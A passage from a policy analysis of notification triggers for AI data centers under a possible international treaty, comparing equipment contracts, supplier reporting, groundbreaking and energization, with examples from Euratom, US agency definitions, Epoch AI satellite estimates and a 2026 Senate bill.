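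In a separate inquiry into the contract for two Czech reactors at Dukovany, a European commissioner asked Prague to postpone the signing, warning that "a contract creates final facts", according to Energy Daily. An AI treaty could forbid developers to sign equipment contracts until the inspectorate has replied or a short period has passed. However, states might not accept a waiting period on every large transformer order.

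The Commission's views on these projects are not binding, though the Dukovany investor says they carry political weight, according to oEnergetice.cz's *New reactors at Dukovany comply with Euratom, EDU II says* (2026). They have more force in Poland, where a company needs the Commission's opinion to obtain a construction license, as World Nuclear News' *PEJ seeks European Commission approval for nuclear project* explains. A similar condition on data center permits or grid connections would give developers a practical reason to notify.

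The Polish case also shows how the term "first contracts" can cause confusion. The state-owned developer, PEJ, signed an engineering services contract with the reactor's supplier, Westinghouse, in September 2023, but notified the Commission more than a year later. Either PEJ was late or, more plausibly, it did not count a design contract as a supplier contract. A data center rule could avoid this confusion by listing specific equipment, with the duty to notify starting at the first order for anything on the list.

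The Euratom record shows that a notification rule tied to contracts is workable. It is weaker evidence about whether such a rule would prevent concealment, because a commercial reactor needs a license and a grid connection, which make it very hard to keep secret anyway.

### Suppliers as a second witness

The main advantage of an equipment trigger over an FID trigger is that the inspectorate can require suppliers to report the same sale. If a supplier reports an order and nobody has notified the inspectorate of a matching project, inspectors have a buyer, a date and perhaps a delivery address to ask about. To hide the project, the developer would need the supplier to break the rules as well.

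Scher and colleagues would use supplier records mainly to find existing chips. Their draft agreement calls for several years of sales records from chip manufacturers, distributors and server assemblers. Officials would compare these records with the clusters that owners have declared. National authorities would see all the records, while international inspectors would check only limited samples. Scher and colleagues argue that even secret government programs will probably have bought chips through traceable channels at some point.

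Small samples of sales protect commercial secrets but are less likely to reveal a missed notification. Suppose inspectors see each sale with probability *q*, independently of the others, and a hidden project involves *k* reportable orders. They will see none of these orders with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ. If they see a tenth of all sales, they will miss a single order 90% of the time and miss all the orders in a six-order project 53% of the time. For the few dozen largest buyers, the inspectorate would need complete records.

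Baker and colleagues are more cautious about suppliers. They note that data centers contain many specialized components besides chips, and that suppliers' statements and private documents could help reveal hidden sites. But they class this information as a supplementary mechanism, their term for one that is very limited in scope or that a violator could clearly get around. They add that trying to avoid one check can expose a violator to another. For example, a state that builds a data center underwater to avoid satellites may have to hire one of the few companies experienced in such work, and someone there may reveal the project.

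That caution is justified if the aim is to find every hidden data center from invoices. A notification trigger requires less evidence from suppliers, because once an inspectorate suspects a site for other reasons, a single contract or shipping document can prove that notice was due on a certain date. Board minutes could prove the same thing, but the developer controls them.

Foreign suppliers are the most useful source of information about equipment orders, because a government that wants to hide a project cannot simply order them to keep quiet. Wood Mackenzie estimated that imports would account for 80% of the US supply of power transformers in 2025. If the exporting countries joined the treaty, their manufacturers could report most large transformers that reached the United States, although they would still have to distinguish a data center's order from a utility's.

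### Buying in bulk and choosing the site later

A cloud company may order 60 identical transformers without deciding where any of them will go, so there is no particular facility to report yet. If the rule requires a notification anyway, the inspectorate learns only what it already knew, that the company is growing. If the duty starts only when the company assigns the transformers to a site, the notice may come very late.

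Suppose the transformers take 29 months to arrive, the company assigns them to sites three months before delivery, and each site starts running six months after delivery. The company then orders the transformers 35 months before a site starts running but assigns them only nine months before. If assignment triggers the notice, an inspectorate that needs 12 months to prepare would be ready three months after the site starts running. The company could delay the notice further by storing the transformers in a warehouse and assigning them the week before a truck collects them.

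Chips have the same problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or nearly 78%, can be traced to the company that owns them. But knowing the owner doesn't reveal which building the chips are in, and the largest owners have many buildings.

The best solution is probably to report equipment purchases separately from sites. Both buyer and supplier would report a bulk order when the buyer signs it, without naming a facility. The buyer would then keep a record of where the equipment is, much as nuclear operators account for uranium. If it had bought 60 transformers and could show 38 at notified sites, 15 in warehouses and four resold, inspectors would ask about the other three.

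The duty to notify a particular facility would start when the buyer assigned equipment to it. Assignment is an internal decision, like an FID, so the treaty again needs to presume that it happened no later than the date of the first document linking the equipment to the site, such as an engineering drawing, a grid application or a delivery instruction. This does not help much with companies that really do decide late. For them, the inspectorate will have to rely on other milestones, or prepare in advance for a standard design that the company uses at every site.

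When a developer orders equipment for a known site, the order assigns the equipment to that site, so the duty to notify should start then. Otherwise, the developer could call every purchase general stock and postpone the notice until delivery.

### Resale and intermediaries

Developers often get equipment through intermediaries. A construction contractor may order the switchgear, and a leasing company may own the turbines. A server maker may buy the chips and sell finished racks to a cloud company, which rents them to an AI developer. If the duty covers only the developer's own orders, the developer can avoid notification by using any of these firms. The rule should treat an order by anyone acting for the project as the developer's own, and require each intermediary to report whom it sold to.

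Resale can also remove most of the advance warning an order gives. A developer who buys a canceled project's place in the queue might receive a turbine in four months instead of five years. Both parties should have to report the transfer when they sign it. Second-hand equipment is even harder to track, because the manufacturer may have no record of the latest sale.

The obvious remedy for chips is to track each one from the factory, as Scher and Thiergart recommend. Koopmanschap and Barten describe tracking each new chip from testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. They acknowledge that stealing chips in transit becomes easier as the number needed for a violation falls. Existing chips are a larger gap. Epoch AI could not trace some of them to a particular company, and it attributed 1.12 million of these to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies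 and unknown owners. Someone could equip an unreported data center with some of those chips without ordering new ones from any manufacturer.

### When a state makes its own equipment

A state can order transformers from a factory it owns, or transfer them from one ministry to another without a contract. The supplier is then not an independent witness, because it answers to the same government as the builder. Baker and colleagues design their verification methods for this kind of case, in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users may all collude under government direction. The formula for missed orders no longer applies, because one instruction could stop every supplier from reporting.

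The treaty can still impose a formal duty to notify by copying Euratom's rule for companies that use their own resources, which would make notice due before the state factory begins work. Proving when work began would be difficult, because a factory that makes transformers for the national grid can make a few more for a hidden data center without any change visible from outside.

Chips are harder to make in secret than electrical equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten think that covert factories cannot currently produce frontier AI chips, because the plants are too large and complex to hide, and they expect this to remain true for some years. A state with a known chip industry could still divert part of its output, so inspectors would need access to production records there. Most other states would have to buy chips from abroad, so a foreign supplier could give the inspectorate evidence. However,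 the supplier may not know about the project until the building is almost ready. The inspectorate would have to look for work on the site itself to get earlier evidence against a state that makes its own electrical equipment.

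## Groundbreaking

Groundbreaking is the earliest milestone that outsiders can often prove without help from the builder or its government, because satellites can photograph construction. An inspectorate can look for work on the site even if it learns nothing from permit offices, board minutes or suppliers. The date of groundbreaking is hard to determine, however, because US agencies alone count several different steps as the start of construction.

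### How US agencies define the start

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, studies whether certain proposed structures would endanger aircraft. If it finds no hazard, its finding normally expires after 18 months. The developer can ask for an extension only if "actual structural work", such as laying a foundation, has not started. Excavation does not count, so a developer could dig the entire pit and still ask for more time.

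Air pollution law defines the start of construction in two ways, and *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026), a proposed rule from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the history of both. A developer *commences* construction when it has all its permits and either starts continuous work on the site or signs contracts that it cannot cancel without substantial loss. Congress used this term to exempt projects that were far enough along in 1977 from a new permit requirement. A developer *begins actual construction* when it starts permanent physical work on a unit that emits pollution. It needs an air permit first, and data centers normally need one for their backup generators. Since 1978 the EPA has let developers clear and grade land, order equipment and store it on site while they wait for the permit, but not lay foundations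 or underground pipes.

In May 2026 the EPA proposed moving this point much later. Under the proposal, developers could build some foundations, utility connections and building shells before getting an air permit, as long as those parts emit nothing. The agency's announcement, EPA (2026), named data centers among the projects that would benefit. The change was still a proposal in the autumn, according to National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review?* (2026).

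Wind and solar farms had to begin construction by 4 July 2026 to escape an early end to their tax credits, so the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has to determine when construction began. Under the IRS's *Beginning of Construction Requirements for Purposes of the Termination of Clean Electricity* (2025), construction begins with "physical work of a significant nature". Digging a foundation qualifies, but clearing the site or reshaping the land does not. Off-site factory work can also qualify, for example if a manufacturer makes transformers for the project under a binding contract and doesn't normally keep them in stock. Developers could once qualify by spending 5% of a project's cost instead, but the IRS withdrew that option for most wind and solar projects.

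An invented timeline for one data center shows how much the choice among these definitions matters. A factory starts making custom transformers six months before crews begin clearing the site. One month before clearing, with all permits in hand, the developer signs a construction contract that would be expensive to cancel. Counting from the start of clearing, crews start digging foundations in month 3, pour concrete in month 4 and install the generators in month 11. The first hall starts running in month 15.

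| Definition | First act that counts | What the developer can do beforehand | Months before operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS physical work | Factory starts the transformers | Design, finance, obtain permits | 21 |
| EPA "commence" | Developer signs the construction contract | Place orders it can still cancel | 16 |
| IRS physical work, on site only | Crews dig the foundations | Clear and reshape the land | 12 |
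| FAA structural work | Crews pour the foundations | Clear the land and dig the pit | 11 |
| EPA "begin actual construction", current | Crews pour the foundations | Clear, grade, store equipment on site | 11 |
| EPA "begin actual construction", proposed | Crews install the generators | Finish the foundations and the shell | 4 |

The earliest and latest start dates are 17 months apart. An inspectorate that needs a year to prepare would be ready just in time if digging foundations counted as the start, but eight months late under the EPA's proposal.

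### Building up to the line

Some developers want the legal start of construction to come early, and others want it to come late. A wind farm's owner wants it early and may do a little work just to qualify for the tax credit. A factory owner waiting for an air permit wants to do as much work as possible before construction legally starts. A company hoping to delay notification would have the same incentive as the factory owner, so air permits are the better guide to what it would try.

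The EPA has answered such requests for more than 40 years. In 1981 it decided that crews could demolish buildings and clear land for a General Motors project in Detroit without a permit. In 1993 it decided that the paper company Georgia Pacific could not excavate or build a retaining wall without one, because it considered this work costly, permanent and integral to the project, unlike the clearing and grading it had allowed before. Two years later it told Minnesota that cold weather was no reason to let builders pour footings early.

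In 2025, the chipmaker TSMC wanted to build the core and shell of an Arizona factory before it had an air permit, leaving out any foundations, pipes or ducts for polluting equipment. The EPA told the county that it could allow this. If a treaty used the same definition, a developer could build a whole data hall before the duty to notify began. An environmental lawyer quoted in Truthout's *Trump’s EPA Wants to Fast-Track Construction of Gas Plants, Data Centers* warns that, under the 2026 proposal, a gas plant could be nearly complete before officials decided on its permit.

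Starting construction before review also puts pressure on the regulator to approve the project. In 1978 EPA staff worried about having a "white elephant" on their hands, because it is hard to refuse a permit when refusal would leave an expensive building idle. In 1996 the agency made the same argument about companies that put "equity in the ground". National Law Review's *Data Centers and Air Quality* notes that developers who build early under the new proposal would do so at their own risk, since they might have to alter or remove what they had built. Formally the developer bears that risk, but an official who has to order the demolition also bears some of it. An inspectorate that objected to a floor plan after the walls were up would face the same pressure.

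The tax rules show the opposite problem, that developers could rush to start construction before a deadline. When the IRS withdrew the spending option, it left it open to projects that began construction before 2 September 2025. Mondaq's *IRS Issues New Begin Construction Rules for Solar and Wind Projects* (2025) noted that developers still had about two weeks to use it. An AI treaty would create a similar rush if it exempted projects already under construction when it took effect. The IRS discourages token starts by requiring continuous construction, and it presumes a developer has met this requirement if the solar or wind farm is running within four calendar years after the year construction began. A treaty with an exemption would need a similar rule, probably with a shorter limit.

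The best definition of groundbreaking for notification is probably the first physical change to the site made for the project, including demolition, clearing and grading. A developer could still survey the land and drill test holes without notifying, but could do little else. In the example, this definition gives four more months of warning than the FAA's wording, and at New Carlisle clearing came seven months before the reported start of construction. It would also produce more false alarms from developers who clear land and then stall. A developer might claim that it cleared the land for another purpose, so the treaty should presume that clearing was for the data center if the data center's foundations follow within, say, a year.

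### What an analyst can see at each stage

Clearing is the easiest stage to see. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten meters per pixel, are detailed and frequent enough to date it. The developer Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground in Ajman, and an image from the previous day shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth. The Federation of American Scientists considers the announcement accurate, although it calls "breaking ground" a subjective term. An image from May had shown fenced construction yards on the site, but nothing that suggested a data center.

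Foundations show the size and shape of the building. The Federation thinks they may also show how the rows of server racks will run, which would allow an early guess at capacity. The roof soon covers this evidence, so the inspectorate needs a sharp image taken in the few months before then. Images of foundations can also expose exaggerated claims of progress. Khazna said in April 2025 that its steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows that crews had not finished laying the foundations. The steel was still only nearing completion in August.

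It is hard to tell a building's purpose from its finished roof, because data halls tend to have large, flat, pale roofs, as do many warehouses. If an analyst sees only trucks and loading areas around the edge, the building is probably a warehouse.

A substation is a stronger clue. In the United States it usually looks like a gray slab with steel frames, transformers and cables, but in China and the United Arab Emirates it may be inside a building. It may also serve a neighboring factory rather than the data center. Its size roughly indicates the planned power. At Colossus 1, an analyst could infer that a third substation would supply about 150 megawatts because it was about as large as one the utility had already described. The utility's plans later confirmed the figure.

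Epoch AI identifies AI data centers by a combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a nearby substation. The cooling equipment is usually decisive. Cooling units are rectangular and have fans on top, while generators stand in rows beside the building and have no fans. In the Federation's list of construction stages, most of this equipment arrives after the roof and outer walls.

An analyst working only from images can therefore date the start of construction precisely, but may not learn what crews are building until construction is nearly finished. If the cooling plant is the first convincing sign, the analyst would have about five months' notice or less before the data center starts operating, because Epoch usually allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation.

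Other information can shorten the search. Epoch's researchers found Amazon's site in Madison County, Mississippi, after a newspaper report named the county. They saw a large patch of cleared land, then recognized the buildings because they matched an Amazon data center in Indiana. The Federation doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large data centers without such a lead, because the buildings may look too generic. Cloud can hide a site for weeks, and a recent high-resolution image can cost several thousand dollars. An inspectorate could afford many such images, but not monthly images of every large building site in the world.

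### How accurately analysts can estimate power

Once the cooling plant is visible, Epoch counts the units and estimates how much heat each can remove from its type, size and fans. It then calculates the power available to the computers:

*IT power* = *capacity per unit* × *number of units* / *cooling overhead*

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide, and calculated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow in a permit document implies almost the same capacity.

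Other estimates are less exact. According to Epoch, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, based on equipment specifications. Where Epoch had another value for comparison, its estimates were 77% to 118% of that value. Epoch also reports that estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. These tests somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch adjusted the model using the same reference data after finding larger errors.

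The error in estimating a site's power capacity matters most near the treaty's size threshold. Suppose the threshold is 100 megawatts of IT power and that overestimates and underestimates are equally common. To be 90% confident that a site exceeds the threshold, the inspectorate would need an estimate of at least 140 megawatts. An estimate of 110 megawatts would justify asking about the site, but not alleging a violation. If the threshold is a number of chips instead, the analyst also has to infer which chips the owner will install, which adds more error.

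Large mistakes usually come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard halls have no obvious fans outside, so the model doesn't cover them, although one hall can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. Until then, an owner who wanted to avoid notice could choose it without hiding anything.

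### Can outsiders prove a breach?

The argument for a groundbreaking trigger is that a builder has to disturb the site, and archived images show when it did. Once analysts recognize a data center, they can search the archive for the first clearing. The builder cannot backdate the clearing as it could a permit or board minutes, and analysts do not need information from suppliers or officials. If the inspectorate has no notification on file, it has proof of a breach, much as the IAEA had its own evidence when Iran started excavating for the IR-360 reactor. Few projects fail after groundbreaking, so the rule also produces few false alarms.

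Events at Colossus 1 support this argument, because outsiders there counted equipment from above and compared the number with a legal limit. By April 2025, photographs from a specially arranged flight showed 35 gas turbines at the site. According to the Federation, xAI had permission for 15. The company started removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

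But being caught may not have deterred the company for long. Mondaq's *EPA Hands Over AI Data Center Regulation To States And Communities* reports that three advocacy groups sued xAI in April 2026, alleging that it ran 57 turbines without permits at Colossus 2.

Deterrence is also the weak point in the argument for groundbreaking. In the earlier invented example, some reluctant owners reported at groundbreaking because outsiders could prove a breach. But suppose a data center starts operating 15 months after groundbreaking, and analysts identify the site only five months before it starts. An owner who stays silent then gets ten months of secrecy, and will report on time only if the penalty for late notice outweighs that benefit. A modest penalty suits an honest owner's paperwork mistake but would not be enough here, so the treaty should distinguish a late notice from a site that inspectors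 had to find themselves.

If the inspectorate sees large foundations beside a high-voltage line and has no matching notification, it can also ask the state what the building is for, even if it isn't yet sure the building is a data center. If the state answers falsely, the arrival of cooling units would later reveal a second breach, in addition to the failure to notify.

### Converted buildings and Colossus 1

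A groundbreaking trigger works worst when a developer puts a data center in an existing building. xAI built Colossus 1 inside a former factory, so there was no land clearing or roof construction for analysts to use in dating the project.

The site later became conspicuous. An October 2025 image shows three substations, a row of turbines, cooling towers and smaller chillers around the old building. Epoch's cooling model estimates the site's power at roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, a wide range that includes the published figure of 300. But the best early clue was a satellite image that the local utility published in July 2024, with labels marking an existing 8-megawatt substation and the planned location of a 150-megawatt one. The image was taken in April 2023, before xAI had chosen the site, so only the labels revealed the project. They were published about two months before the chips were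 running, by Musk's account.

For conversions, the treaty would have to define the start of work differently. It could count work as starting when cooling, generation or high-voltage equipment is first installed for the project, or when structural or electrical work begins inside the building, whichever is earlier. Analysts can date the outdoor equipment, but they cannot see the work indoors. Even an honest owner would give little warning. If the 122 days Musk claimed covered all the work, an inspectorate that needed 12 months would have been about eight months late.

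Smaller data centers are even harder to identify. The Federation warns that they may occupy ordinary commercial buildings with none of the features visible at larger sites. A groundbreaking trigger will miss more notifiable facilities if the parties set a lower size threshold.

### New halls on a declared campus

When an owner adds a hall to a campus that inspectors already visit, concealment is less of a concern than whether the first notification covers the new hall. If it does, an owner could declare one modest hall and keep expanding without further notice. The treaty should require a new notification when work starts on each additional building, even one too small to count on its own.

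Owners could still try to divide a campus into separate small projects. The IRS has a useful list of signs that several facilities are really one project, including a single owner, adjoining land, a shared substation, a common permit, a master construction contract and the same loan. The IRS makes its final judgment in the year the last facility enters service, but an inspectorate would have to decide earlier, when the first foundations appear, using plans that may change.

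An expansion may also differ from ordinary construction. According to Epoch's notes, quoted in beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio combines weatherproof tents, rented data center space and Meta's usual buildings. A tent on an existing slab might not need a new foundation, and a rented hall needs no construction. The definition of groundbreaking should therefore include putting up any structure for the project, and leases need a different trigger.

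Computing power can grow without any construction. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the campus's IT power will rise by two-thirds, from 237 to 395 megawatts, by the third quarter of 2028, while its computing power grows about four and a half times. Newer chips presumably account for much of the difference, and an owner can install them in an existing hall. Only regular updates on the chips would reveal such an upgrade.

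### Underground and military sites

Digging a tunnel disturbs the ground too. Wasil and colleagues cite the Open Nuclear Network's use of commercial images to identify new tunneling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. But analysts already knew what Lop Nur was for. At Fordow, images showed when the excavation took place but not what it was for. A state that reused an old tunnel would leave no new excavation to find.

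The later clues are also weaker underground. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a builder might pump waste heat into a large body of water, or put a data center inside a power plant to disguise its energy use. Either would remove part of the combination that Epoch relies on. Construction would be harder and probably slower, so the method suits a patient government better than a company racing its rivals.

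A surface building on a military base is easier to photograph, but its owner can refuse to explain it. Bases have many legitimate reasons for large generators and guarded halls, and a state may not want foreign inspectors to check them. Wasil and colleagues propose that parties commit not to interfere with each other's monitoring, as in the START nuclear treaties. An AI treaty could go further and forbid builders from covering foundations or cooling equipment to hide them from satellites. A large tent over a building site would then be a breach even if nobody knew what was underneath. States would probably demand exceptions for weapons projects, and a government could use one to hide a data center.

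### How much warning is left

If inspectors needed a year to prepare, notification at groundbreaking would have come too late at Colossus 2 and left only four months to spare at Abilene and New Carlisle. If they needed six months, it would have left at least two months to spare in all five of Epoch's timelines, but would still have come about two months too late at Colossus 1. An inspectorate that relied on groundbreaking would therefore need trained teams and standard monitoring equipment ready before it knew which sites they would go to.

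The EPA's proposal could give inspectors a longer warning at some US sites, because developers would start building while they waited for an air permit. It could also produce more false alarms, since some of the building shells would never get a permit. Inspectors would have to keep these cases open, because work could resume indoors without a new groundbreaking to alert them.

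## Energization

By the time a data center has power, outsiders can usually tell what the building is for. In the invented example, an energization trigger produced no false alarms but also gave no warning, because facilities there start computing on the day they get power. In practice, the two events can be weeks or years apart, depending on what "energization" means.

"Energization" could refer to any of five events: the substation can first deliver power to the site, the operator switches on the first hall, technicians install the chips, a user runs the first real computing job, or the campus reaches full capacity with the last hall running.

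### Five events at one campus

OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, opened one building at a time. Crusoe developed it, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Most dates in the table come from Epoch AI, which estimated several of them. The dates for power and the first workloads come from Crusoe (2025) and OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025).

| Event | Date | Computing power in full operation (H100-equivalents) |
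|---|---|---|
| Utility-scale substation built | 2022 | 0 |
| Crews start clearing land | 31 May 2024 | 0 |
| First two buildings have power | By about June 2025 | 0 |
| First racks of chips arrive | June 2025 | 0 |
| First workloads | By 22 July 2025 | Part of one building |
| Building 1 fully running | 26 September 2025 | 127,000 |
| Building 2 fully running | 24 December 2025 | 255,000 |
| Buildings 3 and 4 running | 23 May 2026 | 509,000 |
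| Buildings 5 and 6 running | 10 September 2026 | 764,000 |
| Buildings 7 and 8 running | 1 November 2026 | 1,019,000 |

A trigger tied to the first substation going live would have come about two years before anyone cleared land for the data center. The campus's second, larger substation was still unfinished in January 2026, when two buildings were already running. The treaty therefore has to refer to power reaching a hall from any source, including on-site generators.

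The event that takes the campus over a size threshold depends on how high the threshold is. A rack at Abilene holds 72 chips, and by Epoch's figures each chip is worth about 2.5 H100s, so one rack is about 180 H100-equivalents. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the limit for a declared facility at 16 H100-equivalents, which the first rack crossed in June 2025. The campus would have crossed a threshold of 100,000 in September 2025, 500,000 in May 2026, and a million in November 2026, 17 months after the first racks arrived.

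If the duty to notify started only when the running total reached a high threshold, a large training run could finish before anyone had to give notice. One rack at half its peak speed would need about two months to reach the draft treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and 100 racks would need about 15 hours. According to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*, Oracle told investors in September 2026 that OpenAI had trained its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, at Abilene. Two of the eight buildings there had yet to open. As with an FID trigger, the rule should use the planned total for the campus, and the notification period should start when the first hall is energized.

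### Recording an opening or warning of it

A notification at energization records something that has already happened, as does the second report under California's AB 1577. At Abilene, the notification would have arrived shortly before the first workloads ran, perhaps only a few weeks before.

A rule can also require notification a fixed number of days before the facility starts operating, so that every project that complies gives the same warning, however fast the builder works. Under a 180-day rule, xAI would have had to notify about two months before it started work on Colossus 1, which it reportedly built in 122 days. A groundbreaking trigger would have given at most those 122 days of warning. To comply with the 180-day rule, xAI would have had to settle its plans earlier or leave a finished data center idle for two months, so for the fastest builders the rule is effectively a waiting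 period.

The slower the project, the later in construction a 180-day notice would arrive. Among Epoch's other sites, notification would have come about two months after land clearing began at Colossus 2, ten months after at Abilene and New Carlisle, and more than two years after at Fairwater and Hyperion.

### Senator Warner's bill

The best-developed example of counting back is S.5054, the U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026). Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the bill on 21 July 2026. It went to the Finance Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5054 (119th)*. In *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the law firm King & Spalding thought it unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended.

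The bill covers data centers with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, whether or not they run AI. At least 180 days before a data center "commences operations", its operator would have to submit estimates for the first year, including:

- monthly water use, its source, and any water rights or supply agreements;
- monthly electricity use, peak demand, onsite generation and long-term power contracts;
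- the type and capacity of backup power, the fuel stored for it and its emissions.

The operator would also report setback rules, which set how far buildings must stand from the property line. The list leaves out the number of chips and the company that will use them, so a treaty would have to add both. Reports would go to the state if it has chosen to receive them, and otherwise to the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency. Both agencies would publish them annually.

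An operator would owe up to $50,000 a day for negligently failing to report, and up to $100,000 a day for knowingly failing to report or knowingly submitting a false or misleading report. The bill applies the lower penalty only to missing reports, though King & Spalding reads it as covering misleading ones too. The firm also notes that the bill doesn't specify which federal agency would collect the money.

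These sums are small compared with the cost of a large data center. An operator that knowingly stayed silent for the full 180 days would owe at most $18 million, or about half a percent of the $3.9 billion that Epoch estimates for Abilene's first building. A company racing a rival might pay that for six months of secrecy. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026) describes a later House bill with fines of up to $1 million a day. At that rate, 180 days of silence would cost up to $180 million, or almost 5% of the building's cost.

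The confidentiality clauses are more useful to copy. S.5054 would void any nondisclosure agreement to the extent that it prevented or delayed a required disclosure, and would override conflicting state contract law. Utilities and local governments that made such disclosures would not be liable to the developer. A town official would need that protection to forward an application to an inspectorate. The agencies could also check the operator's figures by asking an electric or water utility directly for the information the operator had to report. Companies could still keep other information confidential.

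The bill exempts data centers that serve only the federal government, including the intelligence agencies. Data centers that serve both the government and private customers would report only what the White House budget office required. A treaty should not copy these exemptions, for the same reason it should not copy California's.

### What "commences operations" could mean

S.5054's deadline for estimates depends on when a data center begins operating, but the bill does not define what that means. At Abilene, the deadline could have fallen on three quite different dates. If operations began with the first workloads, the estimates were due in about January 2025. If they began on 30 September 2025, when Crusoe announced that the first phase was live, the deadline was 3 April 2025. If the data center is the whole campus and begins operating when its last building does, the deadline was 5 May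 2026, about ten months after OpenAI started using the site.

The treaty should count a hall as operating when any AI chip in it first performs a computation, whatever the purpose. Otherwise, an operator would be tempted to call the first months of computing a test. That claim might be sincere, because technicians do run demanding jobs on new chips to find faulty ones. But the same chips could do prohibited training, and an inspector outside the building could not tell testing from training.

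The planned date can also move. Microsoft told investors that its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin came online six weeks early. If the company had sent a notification 180 days before the planned date, the inspectorate would have had only 138 days' notice. The notification would have been late under S.5054, although perhaps nobody would have been negligent.

A safer rule would forbid operation until 180 days after the inspectorate receives the notification. A builder who finished early would have to wait, and one who finished late would give the inspectorate extra time. The inspectorate could shorten the wait if its equipment was already in place.

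### Why a late trigger is attractive

Notifications made later in a project are more accurate. In March 2025, insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025) reported that Crusoe expected to complete the second phase in mid-2026, but Epoch estimates November for the last two buildings. Oracle's shorter forecast was closer. In mid-2026, it said it had delivered 42% of the campus and expected to deliver another 35% within 90 days, according to Converge Digest. That would have brought the total to 77%, and in September Oracle reported 75%.

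A company also reveals less when it reports this late. By then it has bought the land, the buildings are visible from above, and landowners can no longer raise their prices. The company is also more likely to name the right user, and almost the only false alarms are halls that end up holding ordinary servers or nothing.

A running data center is also hard to conceal, because the power going into the chips comes out as heat. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* describes a survey of Abilene in late 2025 using drones with thermal cameras. The outdoor heat exchangers at the first two buildings were warm, which showed that the buildings were in use and not merely connected to power. SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, overstates the result when it calls the heat definitive evidence of AI workloads on a particular chip, because ordinary servers also give off heat, as do the heaters technicians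 use to test cooling systems.

A thermal image also doesn't show when a building started running. SynMax repeated two dates from other sources, 31 July and 30 September 2025, and could not tell from its own images which was right. A government could forbid the drones.

The utility's meter might give a better date, since power draw rises as the chips start running. But it doesn't measure power generated on site, and Abilene has ten gas turbines with a combined capacity of 360 megawatts. An inspectorate would need readings from those as well.

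Without such readings, outside observers can be wrong by weeks. Epoch AI looks at cooling equipment, construction vehicles and the number of parked cars. In spring 2026, its *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* estimated that four of Abilene's eight buildings were running. On 22 April Oracle stated that 200 megawatts were operational, which matched only two buildings, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that Epoch moved its dates back. Epoch made this error about a cooperative site that investors and journalists were watching closely. Satellite images would be enough to support an accusation that a large data center was running unreported, but not an accusation that notice was 20 days late.

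### What the delay costs the inspectorate

A notice 180 days before operation leaves inspectors about six months late if they need 12 months to prepare. If they need six months, they will be ready when operation begins, provided nothing goes wrong. As with groundbreaking, the rule works only if the inspectorate has prepared in advance or is allowed to keep the chips switched off until it is ready.

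An order to keep the computing equipment switched off would be expensive. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of computing capacity costs $38 billion, including $12 billion for construction and land and $26 billion for servers and networks. On those figures, Abilene's first building contains about $1.2 billion of construction and $2.7 billion of computing equipment. If the equipment loses its value evenly over five years, each month of delay would cost its owner about $45 million, before counting lost rent or any lead gained by a rival.

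Energization isn't too late for every purpose. By the same split, about two-thirds of the money is for computing equipment, so an owner with an empty hall and no contract for chips can still spend most of the budget elsewhere. In practice, the owner has usually ordered the chips by then and promised them to a customer. A government that has promised voters an AI campus would find it no easier to accept changes. An inspectorate that objects to the layout at this stage will probably accept cameras and assurances instead of a redesign.

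### How quickly chips can fill a finished hall

A finished hall can start computing within weeks of receiving its first chips. At Colossus 1, training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to NVIDIA, which supplied the chips. Abilene received its first racks in June 2025 and was running early workloads by 22 July. Filling a hall takes longer, but Epoch considers three months enough to get 50,000 chips running in Abilene's first building.

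Installation has since become faster. Constellation Research reports that Oracle delivered 131,000 chips at Abilene in the quarter that ended in August 2026, or about 1,400 a day. At that rate, 50,000 chips would take about five weeks, although Oracle was working on several buildings at once. Microsoft said that in a year it had cut the time between a chip's arrival and first use by nearly half in its largest regions. Oracle's *From the Q3 earnings call* reports that the time from rack delivery to revenue had fallen by 60% in several months.

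These figures come from companies that want to impress investors, and they don't all measure the same interval. A rack can earn revenue only after a customer accepts it, while a training run can start on part of a hall. The shortest interval matters most to an inspectorate, because a violator could start training before the hall was full. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state must give 14 days' notice before it moves chips. If the chips then went into use as fast as those at Colossus 1, the inspectorate would have about a month's warning, plus the time the chips spent in transit.

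### Chips and nuclear fuel

A reactor cannot run without fuel, so the 1976 nuclear rule set its deadline 180 days before nuclear material arrived. S.5054 uses the same interval but counts back from operation. A data center likewise cannot train a model without chips. Counting from the first chip delivery would avoid arguments about whether tests or workloads count as operation, because it is clear whether a delivery has arrived.

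The comparison is weaker when someone hides the delivery, because nobody tracks existing AI chips the way inspectors track declared nuclear fuel. If an owner filled a data hall with chips from a warehouse, the first sign visible from outside might be warm cooling equipment.

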